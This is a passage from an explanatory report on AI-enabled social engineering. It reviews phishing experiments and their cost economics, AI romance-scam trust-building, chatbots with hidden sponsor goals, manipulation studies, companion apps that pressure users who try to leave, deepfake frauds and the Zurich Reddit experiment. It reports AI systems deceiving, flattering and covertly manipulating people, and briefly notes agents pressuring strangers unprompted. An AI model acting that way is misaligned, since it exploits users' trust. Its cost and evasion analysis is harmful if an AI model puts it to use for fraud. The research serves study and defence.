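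In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding's group with 112 people, GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30% to 44%, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. AI seems to have caught up within about a year, but the click rate for human-written emails fell by more than the rate for AI-written emails rose, so much of the change may come from different participants and emails.

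### Six emails to 9,129 people

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) used a much larger sample in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. As part of a large American university's regular phishing exercise, they sent emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote about half of the emails, following the same instructions. All the emails seemed to come from inside the university, as they would if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account.

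| Pretext | Clicked, GPT-4 | Clicked, professional | Entered data, GPT-4 | Entered data, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the employee's supervisor | 21.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Notice about a coming event | 10.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| All emails | 12.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 4.8% |

The tie is more informative here. The overall click rate was 1.2 percentage points higher for AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.5. Bethany and colleagues mark this as statistically significant, but their reported test value (t = 1.84) is just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. AI had a clear lead only with the notice about the event.

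The pretext mattered far more than the writer. Employees clicked on the supervisor's request more than four times as often as on the job offer, and were ten times as likely to enter data. The researchers chose the pretexts with the university's security team, so the experiment tested how well GPT-4 words a deception that somebody else has planned. They also edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency, which removed some ways a skilled human might have done better.

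Thousands of people received the messages, but there were only six different emails, three from each writer. The results are therefore precise for those six emails but much less precise for AI and human writers in general. Another professional, or the same one on a second try, might have written a better notice about the event.

### A separate email for each person

In that exercise, everyone who got the same pretext from the same writer received essentially the same email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails that AI had tailored to each recipient. The 7,741 participants worked at a German university. Given only an email address, software searched the web, condensed the first five results into a profile, picked a suitable invented sender and wrote the email. The researchers used small models that anyone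 can download, because a criminal might want to avoid a company's online service.

AI's tailored emails reached 3,177 people, of whom 330 (10.4%) clicked. The published figure is 10.0% because it divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered. The click rate for generic emails was 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. Tailoring therefore appears to have nearly tripled the click rate for AI-written emails.

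Part of this difference comes from who received which email. About half of the employees had no public information online, so the software could not tailor emails to them, and they received most of the generic ones. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and click rates in this group averaged about 6%. Comparing similar people therefore suggests that tailoring somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

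A human did more than twice as well as the software. One of the senior researchers, who had expertise in phishing, wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees, with five minutes to read about each one and two minutes to write. The researcher had the same kind of information as the software and used the same invented senders. Of the 99 people who received these emails, 24 clicked, or 24.2% (95% confidence interval 17% to 34%). This is a fairer comparison of human and machine tailoring than Heiding's, but it involves only one human writer, and the models were much weaker than the best available.

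Surprisingly, the tailored emails worked less well on the people with the most public information. People with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of them, compared with 12% to 13% for people with short or medium-length profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the more material the models had, the more they rephrased it and the less of its original wording they kept in the profile. The models may have been bad at picking the one detail that matters from so much material. People with long profiles may also be warier, since they clicked slightly less on generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance.

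### Why one experiment found 54% and another 10%

These two figures for tailored AI emails reflect the recipients more than the AI. Heiding and colleagues emailed volunteers who were expecting messages related to their interests. Czybik and colleagues emailed employees who had received a warning and training material a week earlier and been told to delete anything suspicious. Generic emails also did about three times as well with the volunteers as with the employees, and tailored emails written by humans did about twice as well.

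The AI systems also differed. Heiding's system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of 2024, and kept searching until it had enough material. The sign-up form also gave it each participant's field, which helped it find the right person. It produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. Nobody has tried both systems on the same people, so the experiments can't show how much a better model helps.

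A click rate from one experiment is therefore a poor forecast for another organisation. The 54% is especially misleading as a forecast, because Verizon reports a median of 1.4% in companies' own simulations. The comparison between kinds of email within one experiment can carry over, but even this varies between experiments. Human experts' results range from a tie with AI to a clear win.

### When personal details help

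Surveys can explain why some tailored emails fail, because researchers can ask people about each one. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of them. The least tailored emails named only the workplace. The others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. Between the least and most tailored emails, the average rating of how convincing they were rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share that people said they would click on rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

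Much of this may be due to the coworker's name. GPT-4o mentioned the coworker in 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, and participants said they would click on 47% of those. That implies a rate of about 21% for the other 58, lower than for the least detailed emails. But GPT-4o decided when to mention the coworker, so those 58 emails may have been worse for other reasons.

Wrong details made some participants suspicious. One participant who didn't write lesson plans doubted an email about them, and another became suspicious because the company had no events team. People also noticed when a message came through the wrong channel, such as an email about something their colleagues would discuss by chat or phone. A human impostor with inside knowledge would avoid these mistakes, but a model that guesses from a job title will make some of them.

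Tailoring may also make an attack last longer by reducing the number of people who report the email, since a security team that receives no report can't remove it from other inboxes. Among participants who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as detail increased, and more people deleted it.

These results show only what people said they would do. Participants said they would open the link 37% of the time even though they knew every email was simulated phishing, which is hard to believe as a forecast of behaviour. The survey is useful for comparing emails, but not for estimating how many people a real one would fool.

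*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used AI to generate over 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing messages. Participants found the AI emails less suspicious and better on all eight qualities they rated. But most real phishing is crude, so this is a low standard. A typical AI email contained only one or two facts about the target, and most of the other names and places in it were invented. The researchers sent none of the emails to the 200 people, who were best placed to notice a false detail.

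### After the click

An attacker usually needs more than a click. In Bethany's experiment, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data, and the share was the same for both writers. The pretext made more difference. About half of those who clicked entered data after the supervisor's request, and less than a quarter did after the job offer. Only 34 of the 463 people who entered data answered a questionnaire afterwards. They rated the internal address, which a criminal would not get by writing better, as the strongest reason for trusting the email. They rated urgency as a much weaker reason.

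People are also more suspicious of some requests than of others. In Francia's survey, about three quarters of workers' comments on what an email asked them to do gave the request as a reason for doubt, and several workers singled out requests for passwords. Someone who clicks a link because the email offers something interesting may therefore stop when they reach a login page.

None of these experiments tested whether staff would reset another person's password or approve a stranger's login, and none used phone calls. Heiding and colleagues leave voice to future research. The email results are weak evidence about calls, because a caller has to answer unexpected questions immediately and can't discard a bad draft. A fair test would have AI and professional security testers call the same help desks with the same facts about the same employees. Researchers would count improper resets and record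 how often staff followed the identity check.

### What a target costs

A fraudster doesn't need AI to write better emails if it writes them cheaply enough. Heiding and colleagues model the expected profit from one target as

profit = m × p × q − c,

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the probability of a click, q is the probability that a click leads to money, and c is the cost of the attempt. They set m at $136, an industry estimate. Nobody has good data on q, so they borrow the median rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, 2.35%. A click is then worth 136 × 0.0235, or about $3.20, and an attempt pays if

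p > c / 3.20.

A human expert who spends 30 minutes on each target at the world average wage of $2.25 an hour costs about $1.14 per target, including a cent for the sending address. At least 36% of targets have to click to cover that. The AI system costs about 9 cents per target, including about a minute of human attention and five cents in other costs, so it breaks even at about 3%. If 10.4% of people click, as in Czybik's experiment, the expert loses about 80 cents per target and the AI user gains 24 cents.

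Heiding's expert is slow, however. Czybik's researcher spent only seven minutes on each person, which changes the comparison:

| Who writes, and whose click rate | Click rate | Cost per target | Profit per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 minutes (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% | $1.14 | $0.60 |
| AI (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% | $0.09 | $1.63 |
| Expert, 7 minutes (Czybik and colleagues) | 24% | $0.27 | $0.50 |
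| AI (Czybik and colleagues) | 10% | $0.09 | $0.24 |

All four rows use Heiding's wage, payoff and value of q, and both AI rows use Heiding's costs. With Czybik's click rates, the fast human earns twice as much per target as AI does. But writing to all 3,310 people on the AI list by hand would take 386 hours, at seven minutes each. A fraudster with cheap labour and a short list of valuable targets could prefer to write by hand, while one with a long list would prefer AI. At American wages, seven minutes of labour costs about $4, and neither expert makes any money.

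Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI increases the profitability of large campaigns by up to 50 times. That number depends heavily on guesses about m and q. With their lowest value of q, 0.6%, even campaigns that use AI lose money at American wages. The model also leaves out the work of turning a click into cash.

Building the system costs money too. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. A fraudster would recover that after targeting about 9,900 people if 54% clicked, or about 66,000 if 10.4% clicked. Someone who can copy or buy a finished system avoids most of this cost.

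For most criminals, the realistic alternative to AI-tailored email is mass mail rather than emails written by an expert. Heiding's model counts 15 minutes of work for every generic email, but a fraudster can write one text and send it to thousands of people for about a cent each. An AI-tailored email costs around four cents more, so it has to raise the click rate by only 1.25 percentage points to pay for itself. In Czybik's experiment, tailoring raised the rate by about 4.5 points, even when the comparison included only people with public information. Tailoring used to make sense only for valuable targets, but at these rates it is worthwhile for nearly anyone with a page on a company website.

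These calculations assume that the email reaches the inbox. Czybik and colleagues arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, as did Bethany and colleagues. If a filter stopped nine out of ten emails, a click rate of 10.4% would fall to about 1%, and AI-tailored mail would lose money again on Heiding's figures. Such a filter may be possible. When Heiding and colleagues asked two models how suspicious various emails were, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51 AI-generated ones from their experiment, while GPT-4o flagged only 15%. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which no company would tolerate.

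### Quality or quantity

An intruder who wants to get into a company often needs only one employee to click, so a better writer can save on the number of emails but gains little else. If employees decide independently, the number of emails needed for a 95% chance of at least one click is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At the click rates Czybik and colleagues report, that is 11 emails for the human expert and 28 for AI. The expert's 11 would take 77 minutes, and AI's 28 would cost 84 cents at the reported three cents per email. The additional emails give the company more chances to notice the attack, but 17 more recipients are easy to find at most large employers.

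AI's advantage in phishing is therefore mainly its low cost, which makes tailored attacks possible on a scale that human writers can't match. In tests of quality, AI's results ranged from equalling a communications professional to doing clearly worse than a phishing researcher. All of these tests used models well behind the current ones, so AI may since have matched or overtaken human experts, but attackers could profit from using it even if it hasn't.

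## Can AI win people's trust and then use it against them?

A phishing email has to work on someone who doesn't know the sender. Some fraudsters get to know their victims first, writing to them every day for weeks before asking for anything, and a language model could do that writing. Whoever controls an AI assistant that people already use could skip those weeks, give the assistant a hidden aim, and rely on the trust its users already have.

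### The work of a romance scam

In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of this happens in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader or money launderer.

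According to the insiders, workers first message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest. A senior colleague then takes over and gets the victim to invest. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. These roughly 260 people mostly held scripted text conversations, which a language model could plausibly take over. The article's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division.

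Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages. Nobody reported an AI handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Syndicates also reserve the final stage for their most skilled people, since a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

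### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build the trust by itself. They asked 22 people to chat with two partners for seven days. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations were platonic, and on the last day each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

Participants trusted the AI partner more, and the difference in combined trust scores is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and less certain for how reliable the partners seemed (p = 0.076). Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

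The AI partner got 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners got 18%. In people, that is 10 against 4. Since everyone received both requests, a fair test considers only those who installed one app and not the other. Suppose b people installed only the AI's app and c people installed only the human's, so that b − c = 6. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have chosen either app, as in a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is then

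p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses).

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installs between the AI and the human significant, but the main text of their article gives neither a test nor the number of people who installed both apps. The difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. In that case, six people installed only the AI's app, none installed only the human's, and p = 0.03. If only three of the four installed both, p rises to 0.07, and if none did, it is 0.18.

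The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may simply have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far stronger reasons to succeed. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas real scammers lose many targets after the first few messages. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can win more trust than briefly trained amateurs, but not that it can replace a professional.

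Even so, installing software for an online acquaintance is much closer to what an attacker wants than agreeing with a political argument. Ten of 22 people installed the software for the AI, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65%.

Some participants briefly suspected their AI partner, but nearly all of them concluded that it was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but choosing between two partners is also easier than judging one alone. Either way, the conversations contained clues that people could use once they had a reason to look.

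Software had more difficulty detecting romance baiting. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and checked them with three companies' moderation tools. Meta's tool flagged 98% of similar conversations about tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones, and even those were false alarms about innocent remarks. Trust-building consists mostly of friendly messages, so a tool that checks one message at a time finds nothing to flag.

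### Assistants that serve somebody else

To exploit people's trust, an AI assistant doesn't have to hide that it is an AI, only whose interests it serves. Salvi and Horta Ribeiro, who also worked on the GPT-4 debates, tested this with Cuevas in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from an online shop, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Software had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book if promotion had no effect.

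| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

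Participants named any books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Hiding the aim made the chatbot harder to detect but also much less persuasive, so a company or criminal would have to give up some influence for secrecy.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels do not significantly reduce persuasion, but their figures are compatible with anything from a rise of 1 percentage point to a fall of about 12. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate studies two weeks apart, so other differences between the groups may have affected the result. Even so, a label is clearly not enough, because more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

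Participants had little at stake. After choosing a book, they could exchange it for $1, and roughly two thirds did. Because people kept promoted books about as often as other books, Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot had really convinced them. But someone who would rather have a dollar than the book has little reason to resist a recommendation. The experiment also had no human booksellers, so it can't show whether AI sells better than people do.

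In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three that would harm the person choosing, such as a cheap tracker whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

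Participants with a neutral adviser switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of the emotional problems, compared with 42.3% for those whose adviser had secret instructions to steer them towards one. For purchases, the rates were 28.3% and 61.4% (35.8% and 62.3% in the abstract). The high rate with the neutral adviser suggests the harm in these options was not easy to see. Participants also had nothing to lose, because they were choosing for an imaginary user. More than three quarters of those with a manipulative adviser still described it as helpful.

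These two experiments treat manipulation mainly as hidden influence. Sabour and colleagues define it as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden objective, often by exploiting people's biases and emotional weaknesses. Salvi and colleagues use the word more loosely, for steering that customers mostly don't notice. Under either definition, an adviser could manipulate someone without lying.

### Do manipulative tactics help?

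*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) counted influence as manipulation only if it deliberately undermined a person's reasoning. It therefore measured the AI's tactics separately from its effects on people, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version of Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to argue for a particular side using tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second version had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive, and its instructions did not mention these tactics. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to AI. The percentages below are calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues report.

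| Outcome | AI with manipulative tactics | AI with only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on the policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Switched to the other investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a campaign on the policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Invested part of their own bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Gave up part of their bonus for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

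The first three rows include only people who initially preferred the other side. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet in eight comparisons on policy and investment, the first version did significantly better than the second only once, at strengthening investors' existing preferences. The tactics made a clearer difference with supplements, where the second version did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it repetitive and less engaging.

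Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. But these are correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when it was already losing the argument.

In the other experiments, a hidden aim also mattered more than elaborate psychological tactics. Sabour and colleagues gave a third adviser a list of established manipulation strategies, and it did no better than the one with only a hidden objective. In the bookshop, the best predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book were warnings about the other books and dull descriptions of them. The chatbot wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one, but it rarely invented facts. Someone who watched only for threats, guilt or lies would therefore miss much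 of what worked.

The DeepMind studies compare AI with cards, not with people, so a human adviser might have done as well. A conversation of at least five exchanges may also simply have held participants' attention better than six cards. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US on most measures. Actions changed less than opinions. AI made people significantly more willing to invest their bonus, but not to donate it or spend it on a supplement.

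### Goodbyes and flattery

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and their makers usually earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats on each of six popular apps and end each one with a goodbye.

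On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user, for example by complaining that it was too soon to leave or that the character would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this, so a companion app can work without such pressure. It is unclear from the replies alone whether the companies intended it. Users write the characters on some of these apps, and a model may have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction.

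De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages.

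Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Participants did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, although they knew they were talking to software. In another of the team's experiments, these tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially if the language was needy or coercive. Emotional pressure can therefore hold someone's attention briefly while reducing the trust that a longer deception needs.

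Flattery seems better suited to building trust. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots trained on users' preferences learned to flatter people and repeat their opinions back to them, and note that this raises satisfaction in the short term. In Gressel's experiment, one participant described the AI partner as "so positive" and said "it made me feel heard and understood". When Sabour's third adviser could choose from its list of strategies, it most often tried to make people feel good. It did so in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and used guilt in only 5%.

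This evidence is indirect because neither experiment varied flattery alone. The AI partner in Gressel's experiment was also attentive and curious about people's lives, which may have mattered more than its compliments. Sabour's adviser gained nothing overall from its list, but the adviser without a list may have flattered people just as much. The experiments suggest that a warm, attentive AI can win trust, but it is still unclear how much flattery contributes.

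### A known machine or a false friend?

People who trust an AI they know is an assistant mainly trust its advice, while those who trust an AI posing as a person also believe in an invented person with a job, a family and perhaps feelings for them. Finding out that the person is an AI can destroy that belief at once, as when one of Gressel's participants wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Trust in a biased adviser is harder to destroy, because its advice may still sound sensible after people learn that it has a sponsor.

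The effects of warnings fit this distinction. Once Gressel's participants knew that one partner was an AI, nearly all could tell which. Salvi's customers knew from the start that their assistant was an AI and would promote certain books, yet most still chose one of those books. When the researchers later told them which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

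The distinction is not absolute, since people were polite to a companion they knew was artificial. In earlier experiments, people changed their minds even when they knew they were talking to AI. But no experiment described here presented the same AI to some people as a machine and to others as a human, then asked both groups to do something risky, so we can only guess how large the difference is.

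Each kind of trust presents an attacker with a different difficulty. An AI that poses as a person can approach anyone with a phone, but it has to keep up the pretence for days or weeks and may lose all the trust it has built if the target becomes suspicious. A known assistant already has its users' trust and can recommend software or a payment without seeming odd, but the attacker must first gain control of what it says.

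## What have criminals and AI agents done outside the laboratory?

Criminals have reportedly stolen millions by using AI to copy the face or voice of someone the victim already trusted, such as a colleague or a lawyer, instead of slowly earning trust themselves. Other people have used language models to run phishing campaigns, approach possible recruits for a covert operation and argue with strangers on Reddit. Humans chose the aim and the deception in all these cases. But in two incidents in 2026, AI agents (language models that have tools and take actions over many steps) put pressure on strangers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

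### A video call at Arup

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a phishing message, according to the South China Morning Post. Hong Kong Free Press (2024), citing local media, reported that the fraudsters posed as the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious at first, but he then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Fortune (2024) reports that he then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

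AI's part in this fraud is unusually well established. Hong Kong police said that everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation, and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to make deepfakes, which are synthetic copies of a real person's face or voice. That May, Arup identified itself as the defrauded company and confirmed the use of fake voices and images. According to MyJoyOnline, it also said that the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems.

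The employee doubted the message but gave in after the call, so the fake colleagues probably achieved something text alone had not. They persuaded him only of who was speaking, though, and people could have planned the whole fraud and written every line of the conversation. The size of the loss doesn't show how much AI contributed either, since Ubiquiti lost nearly twice as much to fraudulent emails in 2015.

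### A lawyer's voice at Fideuram

The evidence is thinner for a larger fraud at Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and both Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The sources said that in February 2026 Fideuram's chairman at the time received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. The chairman told the finance department to make transfers totalling €95 million ($108 million), mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

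Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped it recover about €53 million. Another €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrencies. These two figures leave about €6 million of the total unexplained.

Reuters' opening sentence describes fraudsters using AI to impersonate senior executives, but its sources detail only one use of AI, the copying of the lawyer's voice. A text message in a chief executive's name doesn't require AI. On the phone call, a model may have composed the replies, or a person may have spoken through software that changed the voice, in which case the social skill would have been entirely human.

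The fraudsters understood how people check a request. The chairman heard from two people who seemed unconnected, but the fraudsters had supplied both. He then gave the order to the finance department himself, so its staff could not have detected the fraud by listening for a fake voice. As at the Co-op, watching for unusual activity was the defence that worked.

Reuters also mentions a smaller Italian case from 2025, in which fraudsters copied a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. He later got the money back. All three frauds used the authority of a recognisable person, which a persuasive stranger would not have had.

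### What attackers ask AI to do

News reports favour spectacular frauds, so they are a poor guide to how attackers normally use AI. AI developers have better data, because they can examine what people ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Verizon published some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches.

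The median account used Claude for 16 different techniques, a breadth that Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years ago. The figure counts the kinds of help an attacker sought. It does not show how many of them worked or how many the attacker could have managed alone. The median was 16 in both halves of the year, so attackers had not begun to use AI for a wider range of techniques.

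Most of this work was technical. About two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while searching for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. Attackers with the highest risk scores used AI for spear phishing about as often as those with the lowest, so using AI to write a tailored email is not a sign of an especially dangerous attacker.

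These accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic had caught the people using them, and Guru and colleagues kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify. A fraudster who asks for a polite payment reminder is harder to recognise than someone who asks for malware, so the analysis may undercount social engineering. It also excludes attackers who run models on their own computers.

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual operations, which Anthropic says are the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. One was an espionage campaign, which Anthropic links to Russia, against governments and military suppliers, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI carried out nearly every step of the phishing, from registering web domains and preparing the servers to sending the emails and watching for victims. The human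 operator stepped in mainly to improve the instructions. In part of the campaign, the attackers abused genuine login procedures to get into email accounts, and they took mail from at least eight organisations.

That saves considerable labour, which agrees with the experiments in which AI's main advantage in phishing was cost. Determining whether AI also fooled a larger share of the recipients would require the success rate of similar emails that people had written and sent to similar targets.

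A Chinese-language operation against Uyghurs in Syria depended more on conversation, though its operator didn't speak Arabic. Claude helped to score possible recruits by how approachable they seemed, wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on what to say next. It also acted as an expert who checked the deception for mistakes. According to Anthropic, Claude refused some of the worst requests, including covert interrogation and creating false personas on a large scale.

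Here AI supplied an ability that the operator lacked. A fluent human recruiter might have done better, but the operator didn't have to find one. Workers in the scam compounds use ChatGPT for much the same purpose. AI can help such people without being an exceptional manipulator, because it only has to do better than they would on their own in a language they know poorly.

Only Anthropic can see the conversations behind these findings, and it has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant. But several cases are embarrassing for the company. Anthropic admits in its report that Claude sometimes gave in when users repeated a refused request or divided it into harmless-looking parts.

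### Why rising losses don't reveal AI's share

Official fraud statistics might seem a way around such problems, because they cover criminals using any company's model or none. The FBI's report on internet crime for 2024 put reported losses at $16.6 billion, up by about a third from $12.5 billion in 2023. AI also improved greatly over that year, so it is tempting to connect the two. But reported losses depend on at least four quantities:

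reported losses = attempts × share that succeed × average loss × share of losses reported

AI can raise the number of attempts by making messages cheaper, or the success rate by making them better. Criminals can also send more messages by hiring or trafficking more people. The average loss can rise because more victims invest in fake cryptocurrencies, and the share of victims who report can rise because a publicity campaign encourages them to go to the police.

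The FBI's total is hard to interpret because complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 to 860,000, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $14,000 to $19,000. If AI had mainly helped criminals deceive many more people, we would expect more complaints. The figures fit better with fewer but more expensive frauds, though victims may just have stopped reporting small ones. AI could still have had a large effect, because better conversations could have persuaded the same number of victims to hand over more money.

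Asking victims whether the fraudster used AI would help only a little. Victims may often fail to notice it, since nearly all participants in the week-long trust experiment by Gressel's team took the AI for a human. Others may blame AI for an ordinary impersonation because a perfect imitation is less embarrassing to fall for.

To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to know

losses with AI − losses the same criminals would have caused without it.

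Anthropic defines "uplift" in nearly the same way, as how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it. Statistics cover only the harm done with AI. Banning a group's accounts could in principle reveal how much harm it does without AI, if its income fell afterwards, but a banned group can switch to another model the same day. There is also no sign so far of a sudden change in Verizon's breach records, where phishing's share has held steady.

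### An undisclosed test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI's persuasiveness outside the laboratory, on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and publicly award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Over about four months ending in early 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand comments written by language models. In some comments, the models posed as people with invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the test, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from their earlier posts.

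In a draft of their results, the researchers claimed that AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. They also wrote that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. If the claimed rate held up, AI's lead would be much larger than in any of the controlled experiments on opinions, and it would be a lead over people who were arguing by choice.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the lead, though. The human rate came from ordinary forum comments, including short and half-hearted ones, rather than from people asked to be as persuasive as they could. Because deltas are public, users may award them for well-written or moving replies as well as for real changes of mind. A false claim of personal experience could also earn sympathy that an honest opponent would not get. And users of this forum ask for counterarguments, which most people online don't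 do.

The results never went through peer review. The forum's moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained that it had manipulated users without their consent. Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics commission issued the lead researcher a warning, and the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. They withdrew the work because of how they had obtained the data, though nobody had shown the results to be wrong. Other researchers still can't examine the results properly, which makes them weak evidence for any claim about superhuman persuasion.

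The researchers chose the forum and the purpose of the false identities, just as the fraudsters chose their victims. The next two cases concern what an agent does when its operator specifies only a goal.

### The agent that invented a reviewer

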